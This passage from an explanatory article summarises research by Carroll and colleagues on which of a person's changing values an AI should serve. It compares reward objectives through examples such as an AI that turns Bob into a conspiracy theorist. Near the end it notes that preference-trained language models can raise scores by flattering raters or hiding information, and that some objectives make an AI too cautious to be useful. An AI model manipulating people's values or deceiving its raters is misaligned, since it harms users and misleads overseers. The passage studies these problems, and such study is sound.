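| Constrained real-time reward | The same as real-time reward, but the AI must leave the development of her values unchanged | The AI may have little it can do |
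| Myopic reward | What she values now, ignoring all later effects | The AI is less capable, and may still influence her in a single step |
| Privileged reward | What one chosen set of values favours | Somebody has to choose the values |
| ParetoUD | What is at least as good as an inactive AI by every set of values she could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

(ParetoUD also requires that no other policy meeting this condition is better by some of those values and at least as good by the rest.)

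Several of these correspond to the standards for judging a restriction. Initial reward uses the person's starting values, so Alice's assistant would keep refusing to order fast food. Privileged reward covers attempts to correct for a person's biases, as the long-run standard does. ParetoUD is a form of unanimity. Real-time reward counts every self, as Pettigrew's average does, but each self judges only its own moment rather than the whole outcome.

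In another example, an AI can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob values the first exposure at −100, but once he has changed, he values each further exposure at +100. Over three steps, his real-time reward from constant exposure is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI maximizing real-time reward exposes him every time. An AI maximizing final reward exposes him even over a single step, because the changed Bob approves of the exposure that changed him. An AI maximizing initial reward leaves Bob alone if he starts in his natural state, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one and would convert him back if he ever recovered by chance. Under ParetoUD, the AI does nothing.

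Protecting a person's initial values can also make him miserable. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An AI that served his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there.

These problems also arise in real systems. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time to real-time reward. They liken the standard method of training language models on human preferences to final reward, because people rate an answer after they have read it. A model trained this way can raise its score by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

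They find that each of the eight objectives can either encourage unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful. They also note that a different story with the same numbers as Bob's could make the influence seem desirable, so we may not be able to tell from the mathematics alone which values the AI should serve. They are cautiously optimistic that designers can find acceptable compromises, since people generally manage to help one another without a theory of whose values count.
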